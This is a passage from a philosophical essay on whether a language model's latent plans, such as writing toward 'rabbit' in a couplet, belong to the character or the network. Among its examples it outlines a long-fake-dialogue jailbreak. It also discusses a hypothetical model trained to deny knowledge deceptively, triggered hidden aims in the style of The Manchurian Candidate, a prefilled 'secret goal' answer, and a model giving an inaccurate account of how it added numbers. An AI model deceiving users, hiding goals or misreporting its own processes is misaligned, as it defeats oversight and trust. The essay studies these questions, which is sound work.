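- The character layer gives the chatbot stable traits and intentions. It makes some continuations very unlikely, as it would be very unlikely for Gandalf to start urging Gondor to industrialise.
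- The predictive ground layer models everything that the text involves, including the user. It doesn't have values in the way a character does.

The ground layer is like a simulation engine, since it models both sides of a conversation. The character and surface layers are more like a person and that person's habits. For the couplet, the ground layer would supply knowledge of rhymes and rabbits, and the character layer would make the speaker likely to try to rhyme well.

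The three-layer model also allows for a more worrying arrangement, in which the ground layer becomes aware of its own situation and controls what the character notices, as a player controls a character in a video game. The predictor, which had been only a mechanism, would then be an agent. Whether current networks resemble this at all is an empirical question, and no one yet has the tools to test the three-layer model.

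### Characters as fictions

Fictionalists deny that the character is an actual agent. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) starts from a puzzle about meaning. On many theories of language, words mean something only if a speaker intends to communicate with them or follows a convention in using them. Mallory argues that chatbots do neither, so their output should be meaningless. Yet people talk to them and learn from them.

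Mallory's solution uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. When a child imagines that a doll is a baby, the doll's position determines where the baby is in the game. Walton calls such an object a prop. A text can be a prop even if nobody wrote it. If cracks in a rock happened to spell the start of a story about three bears, we could still read and enjoy it. For Mallory, a chatbot's output is a prop in a game in which the chatbot is a character who speaks.

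The distinction between character and system is older than language models. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA was the system, and the psychotherapist it played was a character called DOCTOR. Weizenbaum's secretary knew it was a program, but soon after she began talking to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she and others like her were deluded. Mallory thinks it more likely that they were imagining the program was a person, which one can do while believing that it is not.

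Make-believe can also teach us about the real things it uses as props. Mallory borrows Walton's example of the town of Crotone, which one can find by looking for the arch of the Italian boot, without believing that Italy is a boot. The sentence "The poet was leading up to 'rabbit'" could be informative in the same way. It would be true only in the story, but a reader who accepted it would correctly expect the network's wording to change if the ending changed.

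*Fictionalism about Personas* applies the idea to personas and contrasts it with realism, which holds that the model has the persona's mental states, and simulationism, which holds that the model simulates the persona. The paper objects that realists can't explain how training would produce such states, and that simulationism, taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. It advises researchers who study the insides of models to distinguish a model's properties from those of the characters it generates. This advice is sound even for people who reject fictionalism. The "rabbit" feature is a property of the network, while wanting a rhyme is, at least in the first place, a property of the poet.

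Fictionalism is meant to explain why talking to a chatbot feels like a real conversation without granting that chatbots assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) argues that it fails to achieve this compromise. Coding agents are a further difficulty because, unlike a fictional character such as Hamlet, they can delete real files. A fictionalist can reply that the system deleted the file and only the reasons for doing so are fictional. But if those reasons reliably predict which files the system will delete, it becomes less clear what calling them fictional adds. Mallory meant the theory only for the chatbots that existed in 2023. Some philosophers now hold that characters have minds of their own.

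### Is the partner in the conversation an illusion?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks chatbot users are under an illusion when they sense a lasting partner in the conversation. One machine may compute the first reply and a machine in another city may compute the second, so no single thing need be there throughout. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies with Chalmers's example of an online shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world but is a real virtual object. A customer can put things in it and find them there later.

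A virtual shopping cart differs from a fictional one because it can hold things that people can buy. Chalmers accordingly identifies the partner in a conversation with a thread, which is a series of running copies of a model, each passing the conversation so far to the next. He compares such threads to the selves in the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one self for work and another for home in a single body. He is sympathetic to the view that memories and psychological connections make someone the same person over time, which would make the two selves different people.

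Birch's point has less force against a plan that lasts only one line of verse, since one copy of a network often writes the whole line. But this reply to Birch doesn't show that the plan belongs to a mind, because things without minds can also persist.

### An older case: the Chinese room

Philosophers considered the idea of a mind distinct from whatever runs it long before chatbots like Claude existed. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man runs the program without understanding any Chinese.

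A common response, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese, and the man is only part of it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The virtual mind reply holds that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the system, which understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. David Cole defended this in 1991 by imagining that the same room also answers questions in Korean. The Chinese and Korean answers express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker claims not to know the other's language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so if these are minds at all, there are two of them, and neither can be the man or the room as a whole.

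A network that simulates Linda and David in one story is in a similar position. If running the network can bring about a mind that isn't the network, then even if the network doesn't want anything, it doesn't follow that nothing wants the couplet to rhyme.

But Cole's argument shows only that the minds would be distinct if they existed. Searle thought they wouldn't exist, and pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet. The usual answer is that minds may be more like arithmetic than like storms, since a simulated addition does produce a sum. Planning in the thin sense seems to be like arithmetic, because a network that represents an ending and uses it to shape a line has really shaped the line, whether or not the poet has a mind.

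### Where the comparison with a brain breaks down

A brain normally belongs to one person, whereas a network can write several characters with opposing aims in the same scene. Even in *Severance*, the two selves take turns. A network writing an argument must track what both sides want while either one is speaking. It also uses the same "rabbit" feature whether a poet, a butcher or a vet mentions a rabbit, so the feature can't be part of the poet the way Maya's speech system is part of Maya. At most, the network's use of the feature while writing the poet's lines might belong to the poet.

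Another difference is that a person's character develops along with their brain, whereas developers train a network first and then choose the Assistant, which could have been quite different. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* compares this to giving an actor half a page of notes and asking them to improvise, a point it takes from *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. *the void* also recommends that developers not train the Assistant to think of itself as a next-token predictor, partly because the network is the simulator and the Assistant is what it simulates. A chatbot that writes "I am only predicting the next word" confuses the two by attributing the network's activity to the Assistant.

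Networks also produce text that has no speaker, such as the Jupyter metadata that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instead of a poem about cats. No character wanted that metadata to come out right. The sentence that calls for "an accountant" is almost as impersonal, yet the larger Qwen-3 models prepared for the noun. If latent planning can happen where there is no character, then finding it in a poet's lines doesn't show that the poet has a plan. Maya is different, because every sentence her speech system produces is hers, even when the system makes a mistake.

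One character can run on several copies of a network, or even on different networks. Chalmers rejects the idea that the partner in a conversation is a running copy of one particular model, because a service can switch models partway through without seeming to destroy the partner. Congdon imagines two models taking turns to write single tokens. He hasn't tried it, but expects the text would still be coherent.

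A latent plan would be easier to lose than the character if a different model continued the text. Activations at a newline depend only on the network's parameters and the text up to that point. If a second copy of Claude took over in the middle of the carrot couplet, it would process the same text and arrive at practically the same activations, including those for "rabbit". A different model couldn't use Claude's activations and would have to find its own ending from the text, so the same simulated poet might finish the line with "habit".

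## The argument that the two descriptions are compatible

If the network is only a mechanism, then "the poet was leading up to 'rabbit'" and "the network represented 'rabbit' at the newline" could both be true of one process. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The poet ended the line on "rabbit" because the poet wanted a rhyme for "grab it". This explains why the speaker used that word.
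2. Features for "rabbit", active at the newline, promoted wording that led up to the word. This explains how the network produced it.
3. Answers to different questions do not compete.
4. The second explanation mentions no agent apart from the poet, and so no second aim.

If all four are true, someone who knows both explanations learns nothing more by asking whether the plan was the character's or the predictor's.

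A reader made a similar point in an online discussion of the three-layer model of chatbots, in which the predictive ground layer sometimes overrides the character. In one kind of jailbreak, for example, a user pastes in a very long invented dialogue in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. According to the model, the chatbot answers because the ground layer overpowers the character. The reader objected that the character runs on top of the ground layer, like a copy of Windows running inside a Linux computer, and that physics can never be "in conflict" with social life.

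That is right about mechanisms. A Windows program may crash because the Linux machine running it has run out of memory, but the machine isn't opposing the program. The jailbreak looks more like one character replacing another, since the long dialogue makes a compliant assistant a more likely speaker than the Assistant that the developers trained. But the model's author described the ground layer as part of the system's mind, not as something like physics. If that layer is a mind with preferences, it could conflict with a character, and premise 4 would be false.

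### Different questions, competing answers

Premise 3 is too simple, because answers to different questions can still conflict. Suppose a vase falls off a shelf. Ann explains why it fell by saying that the cat wanted attention and pushed it. Ben explains how it fell by saying that an earthquake tilted the shelf. Although they answered different questions, Ann is wrong if the earthquake brought the vase down while the cat was asleep. If Ben had described the muscles in the cat's leg instead, Ann could still be right. The compatibility argument therefore requires the network's workings to be how the model plans, as the muscles are how the cat pushes the vase, and not a rival cause of the model's output, like the earthquake.

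In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm (1968) argued that a complete mechanistic explanation of a person's movements would rule out explaining them by the person's purposes. He imagined a finished neurophysiology, with laws stating which movement a body makes whenever its nervous system is in a given state. These laws would explain every movement not caused by an outside push or pull, without referring to purposes.

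Malcolm knew that some philosophers would appeal to something like premise 3. They held that reasons explain actions and neurophysiology explains movements, so neither explanation bears on the other. He tested this view with the example of a man who climbs a ladder to get his hat, which the wind has blown onto the roof. Malcolm argued that if the state of the man's nervous system is enough to move him up the ladder, he would have climbed it in the same way without wanting his hat, so his wanting it has nothing to do with his climbing.

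Malcolm thought that our ordinary principles about wanting are part of what "want" means. For example, if a man wants his hat back, believes that he has to climb a ladder to get it, and has nothing holding him back, he climbs. If he doesn't, he didn't really want the hat. No discovery about nerves could therefore refute this principle, but one might show that it never applies to anyone. The corresponding threat to premise 1 is that the poet's wanting a rhyme played no part in producing the line.

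Malcolm had to imagine his complete theory, but one already exists for a language model. The network's parameters, the text so far and the random numbers used in sampling together determine every token, and each step of the arithmetic can be described without mentioning a poet.

### If the circuit is enough

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim (1990) generalized this worry in *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa*, arguing that no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. An explanation by reasons and an explanation by mechanism can therefore both be correct only if one is incomplete or depends on the other.

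The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) describes a related problem about causes, known as the exclusion problem. A physical state realises a mental state if being in the physical state is one way of being in the mental state. Suppose a brain state realises a desire and is enough to cause some behaviour. The desire then seems to play no part in causing that behaviour, unless behaviour regularly has two separate causes, each sufficient.

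One solution is that the two states are responsible for different properties of the behaviour. When you hail a cab, the physical details of your brain state explain exactly how your arm goes up, and your beliefs explain why the movement counts as hailing a cab. Similarly, the activations might explain the exact tokens of the second line, and the poet's aim might explain why the line rhymes. But anything that determines the exact tokens also determines whether they rhyme, so the rhyme still has two sufficient causes. Defenders reply that this duplication is harmless because the two causes aren't independent. The reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the two explanations are unrelated.

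According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the exclusion problem also applies beyond minds, to any property that different physical states can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. It would apply to the "rabbit" feature too. A feature is a pattern across many numbers, and those numbers are enough to produce the output without it. The currents in the computer's chips are in turn enough without the numbers. Anyone who uses exclusion to dismiss the poet's aim as a cause must therefore dismiss the feature as well, even though Lindsey and colleagues changed the line by changing the feature.

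Malcolm wrongly infers that because the man's nervous state was enough to send him up the ladder, he would have climbed it regardless of what he wanted. If he hadn't wanted his hat, his nervous system would presumably have been in some other state. Malcolm considered a version of this reply in which the intention is a state of the brain, and rejected it because he thought it meaningless to ask whether an intention is located in the brain. But the reply requires only that the man couldn't have differed in what he wanted without differing in his brain, which doesn't require the intention and the brain state to be identical.

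Few people would deny that about the man, but the poet is a harder case. A story can include a poet who wants a rhyme even if nothing in the network represents that desire, just as it can include a poet who has a liver. The answer to the exclusion problem therefore works for the poet's aim only if some state of the network realises that aim.

### What to hold fixed

James Woodward's interventionist account of causation makes this reply more exact. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he holds that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y in a regular way. Many arrangements of molecules can give a gas the same temperature. Temperature counts as a cause of pressure because nearly all those arrangements have the same effect on the pressure, so once the temperature is fixed, the remaining molecular details make no further difference.

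If the activations realise the poet's aim, researchers cannot change the aim while leaving every activation as it was, just as nobody can heat a gas without changing how its molecules move. They therefore cannot run the test a critic might demand, in which the aim would count as idle if changing it alone left the line the same. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that exclusion arguments make this mistake of holding the wrong things fixed. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that an intervention on a higher-level variable changes the state that realises it at the same time, and that this state is not a rival cause the experimenter has failed to control.

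Feature steering resembles an experiment that Woodward discusses. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a level they chose, regardless of what the cell would otherwise have done. This showed that the voltage, a property of the whole membrane, affected the currents through the channels in it. Steering likewise sets a feature to a chosen strength regardless of the preceding text.

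There is some evidence that a target word has the regular effect Woodward requires. Lindsey and colleagues injected words in many poems, and the line usually ended with the injected word, so the effect held despite many changes in the surrounding activations. The effect wasn't uniform, but Woodward allows for approximate cases.

Which details we can leave out also depends on what we want to explain. Temperature is enough to explain a gas's pressure, but explaining its specific heat (the energy needed to warm a unit of its mass by one degree) requires quantum mechanics. In the couplet, the fact that the network represented "rabbit" might be enough to explain the last word but not why its probability was, say, 0.6 rather than 0.5. Woodward claims only that when a higher-level variable is enough, we may use it without losing anything in the explanation. He doesn't claim that a lower-level explanation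 would be worse.

### How much a cause should include

Stephen Yablo thinks the higher-level cause is sometimes better. In one of his examples, which *Proportionality* (2021) retells in a discussion of Woodward's work, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck at red targets and no others. She is shown a scarlet target and pecks. "The target's being scarlet caused her to peck" leaves out that she would have pecked at any other shade of red. "The target's being coloured caused her to peck" is too general, since she wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. The target's being red is proportional to the effect because it includes just enough detail to account for the pecking.

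In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo defines proportional causes in terms of screening off. One possible cause x screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. A cause is proportional if none of its parts screens it off and it screens off anything of which it is a part. "Part" has an unusual meaning here, in which being red is part of being scarlet and driving home is part of speeding home. Yablo suggests that mental states are parts of physical states in this sense, and wholes don't stop their parts from being causally relevant.

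The exact activation at the newline in the couplet is like scarlet. If many slightly different activations would also have represented "rabbit" and led to the same ending, then representing "rabbit" screens off the exact numbers. "The network represented some rhyme for 'grab it'" is too general, because the rhyme might have been "habit". The representation of "rabbit" is therefore roughly the right cause to cite for the last word.

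If we ask why the line rhymed at all, the poet's wanting a rhyme is a better candidate for the cause than "rabbit", which is too specific because "habit" would have rhymed too. Premise 1 therefore has a gap. Wanting a rhyme for "grab it" explains why the poet ended on a rhyme, but not why the poet preferred "rabbit" to "habit". Explaining that preference would take a further reason, such as wanting an animal that eats carrots.

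An opposite objection is that the "rabbit" feature alone may produce the couplet's ending, with the poet's aim contributing nothing. The feature would presumably have led to the same ending if the couplet had had no speaker. Yablo considers a similar objection to human beliefs and desires, whose content can depend on things outside a person's head. If the internal state would have led to the same behaviour without those outside facts, they seem to play no part in causing it.

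Yablo answers that proportionality only forbids a cause from being screened off by its own parts. Almost nothing could meet the stricter demand that no other candidate screen it off. His rough calculation assumes that each candidate has an even chance of screening off each of the others, and that it meets this demand only if it screens off all of them and none of them screens it off. With n candidates, the chance that none meets it is (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ, which is 56% for two candidates and 98% for five.

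He also uses an example from W. V. Quine to show that an aim can explain something an internal state can't. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to be there. A great many brain states would count as wanting to be on that roof, and no manageable description of the cat's anatomy would pick them all out. The cat's desire is what they have in common. A poet's aim to rhyme could similarly unite the different features that lead to "rabbit" after "grab it" and to "light" after "night". So the aim may explain a whole poem well even though it explains a single word poorly.

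Strict proportionality would nevertheless damage the compatibility argument. Yablo originally held that "scarlet caused her to peck" is false, not just less informative. By the same reasoning, "these exact activations caused 'rabbit'" would be false, so the higher-level explanation would rule out the lower-level one. *Proportionality* reports a good objection from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. X's being 3 can still cause Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect.

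*Proportionality* therefore treats the requirement as a matter of degree. A causal claim is false if it implies a dependence that doesn't exist, as "coloured" does for Sophie. If it omits a dependence that does exist, as "scarlet" does, it is less good but can still be true. On this view, the exact activations and the represented word can both have caused the ending.

### The interface problem

These replies show how a character's aim could affect the text through the network, but not what would have to be true of the network for the character to have that aim. The corresponding problem about people is how explanations in terms of beliefs and desires connect with explanations in terms of the brain's operations. José Luis Bermúdez calls this the interface problem, and in *Introduction* he presents four ways of thinking about the mind as different responses to it. Each has consequences for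 a fictional poet, although none was developed for that case.

Metapsychology's *Philosophy of Psychology* explains that, on the picture of the autonomous mind, ordinary psychology has no connection of this kind with the brain's machinery. Hornsby holds a view of this type. On such a view, we would judge whether the poet had the aim by what the poet says and does in the story, and nothing at the newline could count for or against it. The two descriptions would then be compatible, but only because the experiments would be irrelevant to whether the poet planned anything.

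Functionalism defines a mental state by its causes and effects. Wanting a rhyme is whatever state typically arises when someone sets out to write rhyming verse, leads them to look for a rhyming word, and makes them dissatisfied with one that doesn't rhyme. For the poet to want a rhyme, something in the network would have to play that role while it writes the poet's lines. The representation of "rabbit" that is active before the line is written plays only part of that role.

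The representational picture requires more, because it treats thinking as computation over internal representations with a sentence-like structure, as in Fodor's theory. To intend to end on "rabbit", the poet would need a representation with the content "I will end on 'rabbit'", used the way intentions are used. A feature that stands for the word "rabbit" doesn't represent a speaker or an action. The network might combine it with other features into something with the right structure, but none of the couplet experiments tested whether it does.

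On the neurocomputational view, the brain works more like an artificial neural network than like a system for manipulating sentences, and our ordinary psychological concepts may have to change as scientists learn more about the brain. Researchers might then replace "the poet planned the rhyme" with several more exact claims. The term "latent planning" is already a small step in that direction. It is hard to predict whether anything worth calling the poet's aim would remain.

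These pictures may not exclude one another. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* identifies three ways of relating the levels in Dennett's 1969 book alone. Dennett treats pain as belonging only to explanations of people, as on the autonomous picture. For awareness, he replaces the ordinary word with two terms, which he applies to whole people but defines by what happens inside them.

Reasons are the most useful case. Dennett wrote that what makes something my real reason for an action is that one of the information-processing events causing the action has the content of that reason. By this standard, finding "rabbit" at the newline isn't enough to show that the poet ended on the word in order to rhyme. One of the causes would also have to represent the aim of rhyming. Of the four pictures, the functional one fits this standard most naturally, and it also provides a way to test whether the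 poet's aim explains the line.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers who study neural networks have a formal condition for when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. They call the relation causal abstraction. Let N be the detailed model, here the network, and H the simple one. Three maps connect them:

- σ translates an input to the network into the background conditions of the simple model.
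- τ translates the network's complete state, including the text it writes, into values for the simple model's variables.
- ω translates each intervention on the network, from some chosen set, into an intervention on the simple model.

Write N(x, i) for the state the network reaches on input x under intervention i, and H(u, j) for the values the simple model gives under conditions u and intervention j. H is a causal abstraction of N, relative to these maps, if for every input x and every intervention i in the set:

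τ(N(x, i)) = H(σ(x), ω(i))

Researchers get the left side by intervening on the network and then translating the result, and the right side by translating first and then intervening on the simple model. The condition requires that the two results always match or, in mathematical terms, that the operations commute. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the simple model must also be right about ordinary runs. The set of interventions has to include changes to each of the simple model's variables, or a model could pass without anyone having tested the variable that matters.

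A simple model of the couplet needs three variables. A is the speaker's aim, either to rhyme or not to rhyme. T is the target word. L is the second line. A, together with the first line, determines T, and T determines L:

A → T → L

If A is "rhyme" and the first line ends in "grab it", T is "rabbit". If T is "rabbit", L is a line that leads up to "rabbit" and ends on it.

Applying the condition requires a map from activations to each variable. L can be read directly from the text. For T, the map needs a rule for choosing among candidate words, because the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline. It can take the word whose features are most active, but that is an assumption that could be wrong. Nobody has worked out which activations to read for A in the couplet.

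When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the network wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". On the left side of the equation, τ translates this into a line that leads up to "habit". On the right side, ω translates the suppression into setting T to "habit", and the simple model also gives a line that leads up to "habit", so the two sides agree.

The simple model predicts that the line will always end on an injected word, but steering sometimes failed in both Claude models. The interventions may have been clumsy, the map may use too few activations to determine T, or the simple model may be wrong. At best, the simple model is an approximate abstraction.

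The experiments cover the parts of the model unevenly:

| Part of the model | What would test it | What researchers have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T affects the last word | Change the target at the newline | Lindsey and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in Claude |
| T affects the earlier words | Change the target and compare the wording | Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude; *What's the plan?* steered rhyme families in open models |
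| The first line affects T | Change the rhyme sound that reaches the newline | Ma and Rui did this in Gemma-3 27B, but measured the final rhyme and not the target itself |
| A affects T | Change the speaker's aim and keep the first line | None of the couplet experiments did this |
| A affects L only through T | Change the aim while holding the target fixed | None of the couplet experiments did this |

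The untested rows are the ones that involve the speaker. Changing a rhyme sound from "-ing" to "-ight" changes which words would satisfy a speaker who wants to rhyme, but not what the speaker wants. Andreas came closer to testing these rows with the toy encyclopedia, but that intervention changed an author's beliefs rather than their aim.

A direct test could use two stories with the same first line of verse, one about a poet who loves rhyme and one about a poet who despises it and writes only unrhymed verse. Researchers would look for activations that differ between the stories and copy them from the second story into the first, before the newline. If these activations realise the aim, the "rabbit" features should weaken and the second line should stop leading up to a rhyme. If researchers then restored "rabbit" at the newline, the line should end on it again under the simple model, despite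 the change of aim.

A positive result could still mean that the network represents the genre of the text it is writing and not what any character wants, since couplets rhyme whoever recites them. A scene in which the two poets take turns would help distinguish these possibilities, because a speaker's aim should change with the speaker while the genre stays the same. If researchers found only a representation of genre, premise 1 might still be true within the story, but the poet's aim wouldn't be among the causes of the actual text.

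In one existing result that bears indirectly on A, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards injected words even when they didn't rhyme. This fits the simple three-variable model, in which the aim has no further influence once the target is set. A careful poet would instead notice the bad rhyme and look for another word, and modelling such a poet would require an arrow from A directly to L. So the three-variable model may describe the network well enough and still be a poor model of someone who wants to rhyme.

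If the poet's aim passed every test in the table, that would show it is one good description of what the network does, though other simple models might also pass.

### When the predictor is an agent

Premise 4 is true if the predictor is a mechanism. But Anthropic describes language models as "actors or authors" when it introduces the persona selection model. Taken literally, that description would make premise 4 false, because actors and authors have their own reasons for the lines they deliver or write.

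There might then be two explanations for why the line ends on "rabbit", that the poet wanted a rhyme and that the predictor wanted to portray the poet convincingly. Both could be true, as when Romeo and Shakespeare both want "kiss" to rhyme. But they would be answers of the same kind to the same question, and whether the poet's aim, the predictor's aim or both affected the line would be a matter of fact.

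If the predictor had its own aim, the simple model would need a fourth variable, P, for that aim, with its own arrow to T. Training the network to predict doesn't by itself justify adding P. Researchers would have a reason to add it if they found a state that represented some outcome, stayed the same while the network changed characters, and changed the target when they altered the state. The compatibility argument holds only if the network has no such aim.

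## Cases in which character and network would want different text

Someone who suspects that the network has an aim of its own can argue that, if no character shares that aim, then in some situation the network's aim and the character's will call for different words, and the text will follow one or the other. The question "The character or the predictor?" would then have an answer even for the carrot couplet, where both might have wanted "rabbit". Similarly, if a salesman recommends the best fridge in the shop, whether he did it for the customer or for the commission depends on what he would have recommended if he had earned no commission on that fridge.

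### Changing one aim at a time

We can test whether the plan follows the character by changing what the character wants while the network's task, predicting the text, stays the same. Suppose the poet is a spy who must end the second line on "carriage" as a signal to someone in the audience. The first line is still "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". If the plan follows the character, the network should represent "carriage" at the newline and write a line that leads up to it. If "rabbit" still shapes the line, something other than the spy's aim is influencing it.

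A plan that follows the character does not show whether the network has aims of its own. A network with no aims would write towards "carriage" because the story makes that word likely, and an agent that wanted only to portray the spy well would do the same. Researchers therefore also need the reverse test, in which they keep the character the same and change what would serve the network's supposed aim.

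| What the network is | If the character's aim changes | If only what would serve the network's supposed aim changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mechanism with no aim | The plan changes with it | The plan stays the same |
| An agent that wants only to portray the character | The plan changes with it | This can't happen, since only a good portrayal serves the aim |
| An agent with some other aim | The plan may stay the same where the aims conflict | The plan changes |

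A plan that ignores the character is ambiguous too. A small model might write "rabbit" for the spy because couplets usually rhyme and it has lost track of the signal. The evidence of an aim would be stronger if the same outcome kept appearing under different characters, and by different means when the usual ones were blocked.

### A coin toss in the user's turn

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who asks for one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, which is among the model's favourite tasks. Tails means writing a program to calculate how much poison would do the most harm in a city's water supply, which is among its least favourite. The message stops after "it came up", and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

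They repeated this with 50 prompts, made from five liked and five disliked tasks. Each pair appeared both ways round, so a general leaning towards "heads" can't explain the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still gave a much higher probability to whichever outcome led to the task it preferred. Its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

The speaker is the user, who is just reporting how a coin landed. A network that only predicted text should treat the coin as fair, as the base model did. The result is therefore good evidence against the strictest operating-system view, that a network is still purely a predictor after post-training.

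It is much harder to say whose preference influenced the coin. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the narrative view, it has learned to predict situations in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Defenders of the operating-system view can attribute the result to "persona leakage", in which post-training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the network writes, or in every character it portrays. The user portrayed in this message would then share some of the Assistant's preferences.

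The leakage reply is plausible because the Assistant already has this preference. But the reply makes the operating-system view difficult to test. If leakage can explain an Assistant-like preference wherever it appears, only a preference that the Assistant lacks could count against the view, and the coin experiment wasn't designed to find one.

Researchers could learn more by first asking the model to play a mathematician who dislikes fiction, then having the user toss a coin to choose between a proof and a love story. If the coin landed on the proof more often than chance would predict, the preference would seem to come from whichever character was active. If it still tended to land on the task the default Assistant would choose, the cause could be either leakage or a preference of the network's own.

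Marks and colleagues report a related result outside dialogue. When given a numbered list headed as instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject instead of continuing the list. A filter on dangerous content could explain this, but it is a less natural explanation of the coin result, since "tails" is a harmless word.

In a LessWrong post, Dumas suggests that the persona steers the text towards the outcome it prefers, even outside its own turn. On this reading, the Assistant has some power over the simulator that runs it. Dumas compares this with janus's anecdotes about stories written by base models, in which a character brings out a magic book, announces that its contents will shape later events, and writes in it. The writing is then part of the context, so it does affect how the story continues.

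The magic book shows how a character could steer a text without the network having any aim. But that influence works through words already on the page, and in the coin experiment the Assistant hasn't written anything yet. Any influence the Assistant has in that experiment must come from how post-training changed the network's parameters.

Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like these give much evidence for one view over another. That is fair for the choice between leakage and a network with its own preferences. They do see evidence against strong shoggoth views in the fact that post-trained models usually show no more sign of coherent goals outside conversations than base models do. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 answered a request for a poem with notebook metadata.

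The coin experiment also doesn't show that the network planned anything. The network might have represented the dice problem as the upcoming text and output "heads" so that the problem could follow, which would resemble outputting "an" because "accountant" is coming. Or "tails" might have become less likely simply because the prompt had linked it with poison. Distinguishing these explanations would require looking at the network's activations, as researchers did for the couplet.

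### Alice, Bob and the Olympics

Marks and colleagues also imagine a case in which a system deceives people even though none of its characters lies. A base model has learned to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics.

The network could learn this either by simulating a dishonest Alice, who knows the results and pretends not to, or by simulating the honest Alice most of the time and switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so he would be telling the truth when he said so.

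Both arrangements produce the same denial, but they would lead to different answers to other questions. If the user asks about the Olympics and a 2023 event in the same message, the dishonest Alice can still answer the second question, but Bob can't. So there is a fact here about whether the character is lying, though a single reply may not reveal it.

It doesn't follow that the network wants to hide the results. Suppose the user pastes in a newspaper report of the Games that names the winners. A network that had simply learned to link "2024 Olympics" to Bob would let him answer from the report. A network that aimed to hide the results would find another way to withhold them, perhaps by switching to a character who refuses to discuss sport. Only the second network would have a goal that neither Alice nor Bob has.

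The example is imaginary, so it shows only that the opposing argument could be right about some possible network.

### Stories that turn against their heroes

Suppose a base model is writing a novel about a helpful AI assistant that is gradually corrupted by power. In the second chapter, the assistant keeps a small secret from its owner for kind reasons, which prepares the reader for worse secrets later. The assistant doesn't plan to become corrupt. If the network represented the later corruption and this led it to include the secret, there would be a latent plan that the assistant doesn't have and would probably hate.

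Marks and colleagues mention an even clearer version, modelled on *The Manchurian Candidate*, a story about a man who doesn't know that his captors have conditioned him to kill. An assistant in such a story might be sincerely helpful until something triggered it, so studying its intentions beforehand would give no warning.

To test for such a plan, researchers could keep the hero's wishes the same and change the genre. If the second chapter contains the secret when the book is a tragedy but not when it is a comedy, the hero's wishes can't explain the difference. "The hero planned it" would then be factually false, but it wouldn't follow that the network planned it for its own ends, because novels have an overall structure, and a network that predicts them well needs to represent where the story is going. No one has yet tested for latent planning on this scale.

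A hidden aim may also come from the kind of story the network infers it is continuing. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and prefilled the start of its private reasoning with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". A machine obsessed with paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal. The network probably supplied the kind of secret that fictional AIs have. A chatbot's confession is therefore weak evidence of an aim behind the character.

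Villains are a real case in which a character's aims seem to have too little effect on the text. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains and morally ambiguous characters convincingly. If only the villain's aims mattered, a scheming courtier should scheme well, but something the model learned in post-training seems to soften him. The Assistant's kindness may be carrying over into the courtier, the Assistant may be writing him reluctantly, or a filter with no aims may be changing his lines. The model may also have lost some skill at writing villains. The softening shows that the courtier's aims don't fully determine his lines, but it doesn't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict it.

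### Carrying the one

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model", the paper that traced the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also describes how the model adds 36 and 59. Two pathways work in parallel. One estimates the total at somewhere near 92, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

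The Assistant gives the schoolbook explanation, which doesn't match how the network added the numbers. According to the researchers, the network learned to add by one process and learned to explain addition by another, from explanations in its training text. This mismatch doesn't involve a conflict between the character's aim and the network's. A network that predicts how people explain sums would write the schoolbook explanation, and so would a character who sincerely believed it had carried the one. Both would also give 95 as the total.

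The example does show that asking the Assistant about its plans is a poor way to find out about them. If it said it had thought of "rabbit" before starting the second line, it might just be repeating what poets usually say.

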